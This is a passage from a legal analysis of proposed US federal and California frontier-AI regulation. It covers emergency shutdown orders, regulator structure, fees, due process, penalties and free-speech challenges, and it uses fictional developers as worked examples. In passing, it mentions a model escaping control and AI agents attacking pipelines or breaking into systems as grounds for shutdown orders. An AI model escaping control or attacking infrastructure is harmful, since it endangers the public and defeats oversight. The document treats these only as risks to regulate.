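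But these rules could also prevent a necessary order. If the commission needs five of its seven members present to act, a president who dismissed three would leave it unable to stop any model until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the chair alone issue a short-term first order and requiring a larger vote only to extend it. The chair would still answer to the president, but the other members could end a bad order by refusing to extend it.

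An expert board that only investigated accidents and published its findings might keep some protection from dismissal by the president, since it couldn't compel anyone to do anything. This is uncertain, because the Court said that if anything more was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, it was overruled. A board that reviewed the Secretary's emergency orders, as the NTSB reviews the FAA's, would have a weaker case for protection because the Court treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive work. The president can't dismiss federal judges, which strengthens the argument for giving companies an early court hearing.

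### Whether the Secretary alone can appoint the Under Secretary

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without the Senate. The July bill uses this exception, so the Under Secretary must be an inferior officer, despite the title.

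To decide whether an officer can be appointed without Senate confirmation, the Supreme Court mainly considers whether Senate-confirmed superiors direct and supervise the officer's work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it found a violation of the Appointments Clause because patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the Health Secretary's appointment of a panel on preventive care because he could dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

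The July bill's emergency orders are probably safe from this challenge, because the Secretary issues them and only has to consult the Under Secretary. The rules and IVO licences are more vulnerable, because the bill authorises the Under Secretary to issue them. The government could reply that the Secretary supervises the office and can dismiss its head, since a power to appoint normally includes a power to dismiss. That is a good answer, but a clause letting the Secretary reverse any of the Under Secretary's decisions would strengthen it.

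The challenge would become more serious if a later version let the Under Secretary stop a model without the Secretary's approval. A developer could argue that only a Senate-confirmed officer can hold that power, and a court that agreed might set aside the order to stop the model, even if the evidence of danger was strong. Requiring Senate confirmation for the Under Secretary would avoid that argument.

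*Slaughter* left open whether the president can directly dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head has appointed. This would make little practical difference here, because the president could tell the Secretary to dismiss the officer, and could dismiss a Secretary who refused.

### Why a state can still have an independent commission

*Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's provisions on the president, so it doesn't control how a state organizes its own government. Many states divide executive power among several elected officials. California's voters, for example, elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

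Congress couldn't have copied the initiative's appointment system even before *Slaughter*. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders can't appoint officials who enforce federal law. California's constitution is more permissive. In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the state supreme court upheld a commission on which legislative leaders appointed two-thirds of the voting members. By then, the Legislature had given its appointees fixed terms, so its leaders could no longer dismiss them at will.

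The court considered whether legislators had gained undue control over executive work. Oldham's commission would have been easier to defend on this point, because legislative leaders named only two of the seven members and could not dismiss them without cause.

His draft was more vulnerable where it required commissioners to sign a public commitment to put the public's long-term interests above those of the companies. California's constitution prescribes an oath for public officers and forbids any other "oath, declaration, or test" as a qualification for office. A court might have struck out the commitment but left the commission in place.

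New York's constitution gives the governor more control, including the power to appoint the members of most boards and commissions with the state Senate's consent. In 2025, the state's highest court upheld an exception for an ethics commission that investigates the executive branch. An AI commission would have a weaker reason to be independent of the governor. New York avoided the issue by putting its RAISE Act office inside the existing Department of Financial Services.

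### Fees and the federal budget

Under the initiative, each company would have paid $250,000, $1 million or $5 million on registering, depending on its California revenue, and the commission would have deducted that payment from the company's first annual assessment. The assessment could have been at most 0.5 percent of California revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million. The $20 million maximum would have affected only companies with more than $4 billion in California revenue.

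| California revenue | 0.5 percent of revenue | Highest possible assessment | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million | $37,500 | $50,000 | 0.67% |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $20 million | 0.1% |

The fictional developer Northlight would be the company in the first row if it earned an eighth of its $60 million revenue in California. It would have paid $50,000 a year, although it spends $600 million a year on AI and its models might need as much scrutiny as a larger rival's. The commission would have based the fee for a company with no revenue on its California research spending, so Northlight's fee might have dropped sharply once it made its first sale.

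The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected fees, assessments and penalties to cover this. That is plausible. If the commission regulated two companies that pay the maximum, a third with $2 billion in California revenue, and two that pay the minimum, the assessments would bring in up to $50.1 million. Registration fees would supply $15.5 million of this at the start, and the state could lend another $10 million if the fees weren't enough to set up the commission.

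But the commission would have relied on assessments from very few companies. If one of the two largest had moved enough of its research out of California to escape the law, the commission would have lost $20 million, or about 40 percent of its assessments. This would have given it a financial reason to be lenient with a company that threatened to leave.

The commission's fines went into the same fund, which created the opposite temptation, to punish companies in order to pay its staff. A company that earned $4 billion a year in California and defied an emergency order for three months could have owed $200 million, ten times its annual assessment. Sending the fines to the state's general budget would have removed any suspicion that the commission was doing this.

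State constitutional law also limits how California can raise and spend this money. Under Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, a regulatory charge counts as a tax if it exceeds the reasonable cost of regulation or divides that cost unfairly. A tax passed by the Legislature needs a two-thirds vote. To adopt Oldham's percentages without meeting that requirement, lawmakers would need to show that revenue is a fair measure of how much regulatory work each company creates. The state can spend treasury money only through an appropriation. Oldham's text created a fund for the commission but didn't expressly appropriate the money in it, so the Legislature might still have controlled the commission's spending.

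The July FRONTIER Act's registration fee covers only the cost of the register, so Congress would have to find other funding for the rest of the regulator's work. It could authorize broader fees, as it has for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Authorizing an annual sum, such as the June draft's $100 million, would not guarantee the money, because Congress would still have to appropriate it in a separate law.

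### Staff who could work for the companies

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed a proposal for checks before release and concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". CAISI would need enough people and software to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also noted that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that doesn't exist yet.

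CAISI is a small office for that work. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024, a tenth of the annual sum in the June 2026 draft. In mid-2026 CAISI lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. An office this small may struggle to replace even one person who knows how to test for a rare danger.

An American office with 100 technical specialists, roughly the number at Britain's AISI, would spend $40 million a year on them at $400,000 each, including benefits, before buying any computing power. The June draft's budget could cover that, but the 2024 budget would have paid for only 25 specialists. Divided evenly among five laboratories, 100 specialists would make teams of 20. If each laboratory produced a major model every two months, its team would have two months to assess each one, with little time left to monitor the models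 the laboratory was using internally.

Salaries are a further obstacle. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, while frontier companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Oldham's initiative and the June draft would both have allowed higher pay for AI experts, but neither could match the largest private offers. The regulator would therefore have to attract people who value the work itself or want a few years of public service.

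Strict rules on later employment would discourage the second group. Oldham set the five-year bar only for commissioners and left the commission to decide the restrictions on staff. A five-year bar might be reasonable for someone who votes on whether to stop a model, but it would make a two-year posting almost impossible for a young engineer to accept. A shorter bar, limited to companies the engineer had personally examined, would address the most obvious conflict of interest and leave the regulator with more candidates.

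## Due process, delegated power and penalties

A developer whose model the government shut down would probably sue. Its lawyers could argue that it deserved a hearing first, that Congress had given an official too much power, that the government owed it compensation, or that it could not be fined without a jury trial. No court has considered these arguments against the July FRONTIER Act, which is still a House bill, or the withdrawn California initiative. Predictions therefore must rest on older cases about spoiled food, mines, banks and land.

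### Stopping a model before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment bars the states from doing so. Companies have this protection too. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The Court held that they could do this without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards and recover the value of any poultry that had been fit to eat. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a strip mine immediately if it endangered the public. The law set specific criteria for closures, and a mine owner could ask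 for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court.

So the Secretary of Commerce could probably stop a dangerous model first and hold the hearing later. How soon the hearing must follow depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, which tells judges to weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
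- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The developer and the government would both have very strong interests here. A suspension could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the government would be trying to prevent mass deaths. The result would therefore depend mostly on the risk of a mistake.

That risk is substantial under the July bill because the Secretary can skip notice and choose the hearing officer. The Secretary also has 30 days after a hearing request to decide, so the decision can come as late as day 40 of the 45-day order.

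The developer could cite *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), about a racehorse trainer suspended for 15 days. The Court let the suspension begin without a hearing but found the review afterward too slow, because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. The government could cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed a suspended bank president to be kept waiting up to 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already examined the evidence and indicted him, whereas the Secretary can issue an order without anyone outside the agency examining the evidence.

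The government would probably win a challenge to the 45-day procedure as a whole, because 30 days is a short time to decide a technical case. Its case is weaker if the provisional order ends without a final order, because the U.S. House of Representatives text postpones ordinary court review until a final order exists. Unlike the poultry owner, who could sue, a developer whose provisional order lapsed would never get that review, even if the suspension was a mistake.

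The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A developer who accepted the law but accused the Secretary of inventing an emergency might not qualify. Judges usually avoid reading a statute to shut out constitutional claims entirely, so they might interpret the exception broadly. Congress could avoid the problem by allowing review of any provisional order, including one that has lapsed.

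The California initiative would almost certainly have satisfied due process on this point because it provided for a 14-day first order and a court hearing within 72 hours of filing.

In the earlier example, suspension cost the fictional developer Eastmark $20 million a day. If a judge at that early hearing lifts a mistaken order on day 4 instead of letting it run to day 45, the hearing saves 41 days, or $820 million. If one order in ten is a mistake that a judge would catch, the average saving is $82 million per order.

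The judge could also wrongly lift a sound order. Suppose each sound order prevents $1.6 billion in expected harm, as in the earlier case of a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. If judges wrongly lift a share *w* of the sound orders, the hearing is worth having as long as:

0.9 × *w* × $1.6 billion < $82 million

This gives a limit of about 5.7 percent. The early hearing is therefore a good safeguard if judges correct only clear mistakes, but dangerous if they overrule experts after three days of study. On these numbers, a narrow review like the NTSB's would be better than a full trial.

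### Whether the trigger is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. Courts apply this test less strictly to business regulation, partly because companies have lawyers and can ask the regulator for guidance.

The bill's definition of an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one is poorly drafted, but developers don't have to guess what will lead to a fine. The emergency penalties apply only to people who disobey an order, and the order must describe the risky conduct and the restrictions. A developer would have a better vagueness claim if Congress made it a crime to create an imminent catastrophic risk.

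The separate nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give an official. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official's decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a system in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charges that phone companies pay to subsidize service. The Court asked whether Congress had made clear both the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power.

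The July bill probably passes this test easily. It gives the Secretary a purpose, a harm threshold, a list of dangerous behaviours and some exclusions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is a more open-ended power. The draft would be safer legally if it tied those limits to a named danger and allowed only what that danger required.

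A state commission is subject to California's nondelegation doctrine, not the federal one. California requires lawmakers to settle the basic policy and give the agency enough direction. Oldham left the final definition of catastrophic harm to the commission but listed the kinds of harm it had to cover and the evidence it had to consider. He also required indicators specific enough to "provide fair notice and constrain discretion". A court would probably have accepted this delegation.

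### Who decides what the words mean

Federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Secretary counted thousands of small thefts as a "single incident", a court would owe that reading no deference. The Secretary would get more leeway on factual judgments, such as how likely a model was to escape.

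Congress can still let an agency set a number after *Loper Bright*. The July bill lets the Under Secretary for AI Security raise the computing threshold above 10²⁶ operations. A judge would check that the official had followed the bill's criteria and given good reasons, but wouldn't choose a different number.

That clause also contains a drafting error. It refers to thresholds in "subsection (l)" and other lettered subsections of section 2, but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. Since "l" is the twelfth letter, the reference is evidently to the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model, and a court would probably read it that way. Congress should still correct the error, because a company fighting a very expensive order would use any argument it had.

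*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on agency procedure, so it wouldn't have governed the California commission. Under the initiative, courts would have reviewed the commission's thresholds for abuse of discretion, a lenient standard, but would have decided for themselves whether a threshold gave companies fair notice.

### What a president can do without a new law

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the federal government's powers. It concluded that existing law could not support a complete system of tracking and licensing AI, but that parts of that law could be useful.

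The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president collect information from industry and make companies prioritize certain contracts. The Biden administration used the information power to require developers to report training runs and safety tests. Bullock and colleagues considered whether the government could use the contract power to make unlicensed companies put other work ahead of dangerous models, but thought this would be unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used that power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any use now would depend on a renewal.

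They also thought a president was unlikely to use section 606(c) of the Communications Act, which lets the government shut down electronic devices in a national emergency and might cover servers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader in some ways. A president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power could cover a foreign customer's contract with an American developer, but it would be poorly suited to dealing with an American model that escaped control in an American data centre.

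Export controls are the only one of these powers that has taken a frontier model off the market. The June letter that restricted foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and the company withdrew both models from everyone. A company that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to do this, so a restriction on foreigners' access can also end access for domestic users.

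The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement by notifying a particular company. The head of its export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and weren't legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Two weeks after the letter, the department let approved organizations use Mythos again, and Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions entirely soon afterwards.

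The order's legality is unsettled. A Harvard Law Review blog essay raises the question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. The model's weights stay on the company's computers, and the user receives only text. The government could reply that the answer may contain controlled technology, but that argument is weaker for a recipe or a poem than for working attack code. Bullock and colleagues noted that export rules generally don't cover published software, so export controls would do little about open-weight models.

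An export order also gives a company less protection than the July bill would. The letter set no end date, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A developer worried about the July bill's 45 days without a judge should compare them with this existing practice.

### The tariff ruling and emergency powers

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't authorize a president to impose tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not read that word as including a power to tax.

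Three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear language from Congress before concluding that it gave the executive a power of great economic and political importance. They rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, quoting an older warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so the rejection of an emergency exception is not a binding holding.

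A president who used the Defense Production Act to ban a model within the United States would have difficulty defending the ban under either approach. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would look for clear authorization, and the other three would ask why a law about increasing production allowed a ban. The principal dissent favoured reading statutes more broadly in foreign affairs, which would offer limited support for a domestic ban.

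The ruling is less of a threat to export controls. Export law expressly allows for licences, and the majority accepted that IEEPA lets a president block imports or prohibit transactions. A restriction on foreign access is much closer to those powers than a tariff is. The government would find such a restriction harder to defend if the evidence showed that officials' real aim was to keep the model from Americans.

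An unlawful order can stay in effect for a long time. Importers paid the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. An AI company could ask a judge for a faster temporary ruling, but its customers might leave before it got one. The July bill would avoid the major questions problem because Congress would have explicitly given the Secretary the power.

### Whether the government must pay for a suspension

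The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized a developer's servers and used them, the government would normally have to pay. It is less clear whether an order that lets the developer keep its model but forbids running it counts as a taking.

Courts usually apply the balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider the economic loss, whether the rule upset investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. A developer in a new industry that has already seen emergency restrictions would struggle to show that it expected no regulation. Courts also rarely require the government to pay for actions such as preventing mass deaths.

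A suspension's limited length also helps the government. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A 45-day AI order would almost certainly require no compensation, and a one-year order probably wouldn't either. But a model can become obsolete within a year, while land usually keeps some value. If the Secretary renewed an order until the model was worthless, and the danger turned out to be imaginary, the developer would have a serious claim for compensation.

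Oldham's initiative stated that it "does not take private property for public use". A court would have ignored that label and looked at what the law did. His other precaution was more useful. He copied two tests from cases about building permits:

- *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) requires an "essential nexus" between a permit condition and the harm the permit might cause. The commission there had allowed a couple to rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land.
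- *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) requires "rough proportionality" between the condition and the harm. The city had demanded land for a drainage area and a bicycle path before a shop could expand.

Oldham wanted companies to prevent, reduce or compensate for harms such as job losses. Without the tests, a commission that could delay a model might demand money for an unrelated cause. The Supreme Court developed the tests for land, and they may not apply to AI models, so Oldham wrote them into the measure to let companies use them either way.

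Suppose 1,000 Californians lose their jobs to AI and need $40,000 each in support, for a total of $40 million. If Northlight, another fictional developer, caused a quarter of the losses, the commission could require at most $10 million from it. The commission could not make Northlight build a $10 million sports stadium instead. A court would decide afresh whether the amount was proportionate. If Northlight had paid for predicted job losses that didn't occur within three years, it would get that money back.

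Those rules would have protected companies well, but a company's exact share of job losses would have been very hard to prove. The commission might have spent more time litigating over jobs than preparing for catastrophes.

### Fines and prison terms

Both texts set much higher penalties than the enacted state laws. California's SB 53, which is in force, allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

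| Conduct | July FRONTIER Act (bill) | California initiative (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to 20% of California revenue during the violation, if the company expands a model's capabilities |
| Breaking other safety duties | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to 15% of California revenue for a serious breach of a protection plan or certificate |
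| Missing a required report | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $50,000 a day |
| Personal fines | Up to $1 million for willfully defying an emergency order | Executives: up to $1 million per violation, plus their pay from the period |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for willfully defying an emergency order | Two to six years for certain willful violations |

Even a fine of $10 million a day may not deter a large company. Suppose Eastmark bears $12 million of the $20 million daily cost of a suspension. Defying the order for 45 days would save it $540 million, while the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be $450 million. The threat of prison would matter more to its executives. The Attorney General could also get a court order forcing Eastmark to comply, without proving the irreparable harm that such orders usually require.

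The initiative's percentage-based penalty would have been too small for a company with few sales. Northlight earns $7.5 million a year in California, so three months of defiance would have cost it at most $375,000. Under the July bill, 90 days of defiance could cost it $900 million, more than it spends on AI in a year.

Oldham's text also had a serious gap, because its heaviest penalties might not have covered the simplest way to defy a shutdown order, which is to keep running an existing model. Its 20 percent fine and its prison term for defying an emergency order applied only to a "capability expansion", such as releasing a stronger model, and a company that kept running an existing model might not have expanded anything. Unless the company had also broken its protection plan or certificate, the commission would have had to use the general fine of up to $50 million.

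The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", which the Supreme Court has defined as those grossly disproportionate to the offence. The Court has not decided whether this ban protects companies. If it does, Eastmark would have little chance of overturning a $10 million daily fine for knowingly leaving a dangerous model running. A company fined $1 million a day for an honest paperwork mistake would have a much better argument. The bill sets only maximum fines, so a judge could avoid the constitutional issue by imposing a smaller one.

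### When a federal fine needs a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned a fine that the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed on an investment manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, mainly because the fine was meant to punish, and courts with juries traditionally imposed such penalties.

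In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on June 4, 2026, the Court explained how agencies can still begin such cases. The FCC had ordered phone companies to pay penalties for mishandling customers' location data, including $57 million from AT&T. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then had to prove the whole case to a jury before the government could collect. The FCC's findings had no effect at that trial.

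The July bill avoids most of this problem because neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary could collect its large fines alone. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in would enforce the $1 million daily penalties. Only the US Attorney General could sue for the $10 million penalties, and a developer could demand a jury trial on whether it had broken the law.

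However, the jury would have less to decide than in *AT&T*, because the bill bars courts from reconsidering the validity of a final emergency order during an enforcement case. The jury could decide whether Eastmark kept its model running, but not whether the model was dangerous. This limit is probably constitutional, because an order to stop an activity resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally issued without juries, and because Eastmark could already have challenged the final order in court.

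Punishing a company for defying a provisional order is more doubtful, since no court could yet have reviewed the order on ordinary grounds. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court objected to penalties so severe that companies were afraid to challenge a law in court. Eastmark could raise the same objection to a fine of $10 million a day during those first weeks, though an early court hearing would largely resolve it.

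A state regulator has more freedom, because the Seventh Amendment applies only to federal courts. The California commission could have imposed its own fines without violating *Jarkesy*. California's constitution has a separate right to a jury, but the state supreme court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that it doesn't cover civil penalties under two major consumer protection laws. The same court had earlier stopped a local rent board from awarding triple damages, because that intruded too far on the courts' role. It might have objected to a fine of 20 percent of revenue for the same reason. A defendant facing years in prison, however, has a right to a jury in both state and federal court.

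Congress could let an AI regulator issue its own preliminary fines by copying the FCC's system. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such fines should carry no interest or penalty for nonpayment before trial, and that the agency should not use them against the company in other matters. It also points out that the Justice Department might decline to sue, even if the agency had found a violation. Congress could avoid that by letting the regulator sue on its own, though it would then have to hire trial lawyers as well as AI experts.

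## Free speech and orders that block a model

A developer could also argue that blocking its model is censorship. The First Amendment gives its strongest protection against a "prior restraint", an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. If a model counts as speech, a regulator that blocks its release may be imposing a prior restraint, whether it uses a licence or an emergency order. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech, so both sides must argue from older cases.

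### The rule against prior restraint

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance. The Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as a wartime ban on printing the sailing dates of troop ships. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A 2 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster could justify an emergency order under the cost test described earlier, but it would fall far short of Stewart's standard.

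Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that have safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state scheme that required theatres to submit films to censors before showing them, because a rejected film could wait months for a judge. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that it could lawfully stop the film. In a 1971 case about customs officers who seized allegedly obscene imports, the Court gave the government 14 days to start proceedings and the trial judge 60 days to finish them.

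Anthropic's draft bill would satisfy *Freedman* most easily, because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The July FRONTIER Act, still a House bill, would be harder to defend because it postpones ordinary court review for weeks, and its narrow exception for constitutional claims might not cover a complaint that a particular order was censorship. The MONITOR Act, a Senate licensing bill, would need a firm deadline for decisions to meet the *Freedman* standard.

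These safeguards may not be necessary if the scheme does not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in a park. Whether a safety regulator must provide them therefore depends largely on whether a court thinks the regulator is judging a model's words or its effects.

### Code and weights

The argument that software is speech comes from a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the licensing rule was a prior restraint. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one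 another. It did not extend its ruling to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights. They compare the weights to object code because nobody can read trillions of parameters as an explanation of anything.

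The comparison is reasonable but not decisive. Developers publish weights partly so that other researchers can study them. Another appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that a program doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because a computer can run it.

Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict them for what they do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The appeals court agreed that source code is protected but applied "intermediate scrutiny" because code also performs a function. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than that interest requires. The *Corley* court applied the same test and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

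Governments have won most of the later software cases. Mark and Scher list decisions that upheld restrictions on nuclear simulation software and on code for making untraceable guns. In another, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The court held that these signals weren't protected speech, because customers were supposed to follow them automatically. The commands an AI agent types into a pipeline's control system are similar, because the system carries them out automatically.

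Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech case against California's vetoed SB 1047 "quite weak". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) was more cautious, warning in comments to the federal government that the First Amendment might require officials to tailor any limits on open models.

### What a model writes

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

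The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The decision offers a regulator only limited help because it was one trial judge's ruling early in a lawsuit over harm that had already happened, and nobody was asking her to take a model offline before it caused harm.

According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the mother's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to communicate and that a language model has none. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) also argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, and warns that protecting them would threaten safety laws. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says that Conway's doubts defied "law and logic".

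Mark and Scher take a position between these. They see no basis yet for giving a model its own speech rights, but a person who uses one to write an essay is still speaking. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. A developer could rely on that case without proving that its model intends anything.

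If a model's output is speech, a rule aimed at its content must usually pass strict scrutiny. The government has to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Mark and Scher expect some AI safety rules to face strict scrutiny, because testing a model for bioweapon instructions means examining what it writes. They add that safety training can also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions, which would give critics another reason to call it censorship.

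They think the government could still win by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the training would lead to an attack. That helps a regulator whose evidence is a forecast. But the law in *Holder* covered only help given to or coordinated with named groups and left people free to speak independently, so a developer that publishes a model for everyone has a stronger free-speech claim than someone who trains a terrorist group.

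### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the nearest precedent for stopping the publication of dangerous technical knowledge. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer said he had worked out the design from public sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it.

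A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. The earlier cost test follows the same logic.

About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the order had been lawful, so the ruling has little authority.

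An AI regulator could argue that a capable model is more dangerous than an article because it can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes. But the government had tested hydrogen bombs and knew what they could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents give officials better evidence about cyberattacks, though not about mass deaths.

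The order in that case lost its purpose once one outsider had published the information. A judge asked to block a set of open weights would likewise want to know whether copies or equally capable models were already available. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find the same software flaws. If that is true, an order against one company restricts speech without removing much of the danger.

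### Open weights, customer access and internal use

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues three orders to Northlight, the fictional developer. The first bars it from publishing its model's weights, the second from serving the model to customers, and the third from using the model internally. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, similarly distinguishes between export controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to the running model.

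Northlight's free-speech argument is strongest against the first order, because the government is stopping it in advance from publishing something to the world. Northlight can cite *Bernstein* and the Pentagon Papers case. The Secretary would cite *Junger* and say that the order concerns what the file can do. The Secretary's case is stronger if Northlight can still publish its research paper and training code, because the ideas then stay in circulation. An order that also banned the paper would be a classic prior restraint.

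Northlight can no longer rely much on the code cases against the second order, because the weights stay on its own computers and customers see only answers. It would have to argue that the answers are speech, or that its customers have a right to read them. Customers might sue too. On June 23, 2026, the company Legion LegalTech challenged the export order against Anthropic's models, arguing that a model and its outputs are "informational materials", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A federal sanctions law exempts such materials. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

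The government could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) in response. Officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent this because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Taking a whole model offline because its agents are attacking pipelines is similar. Customers could also keep reading and writing with other models.

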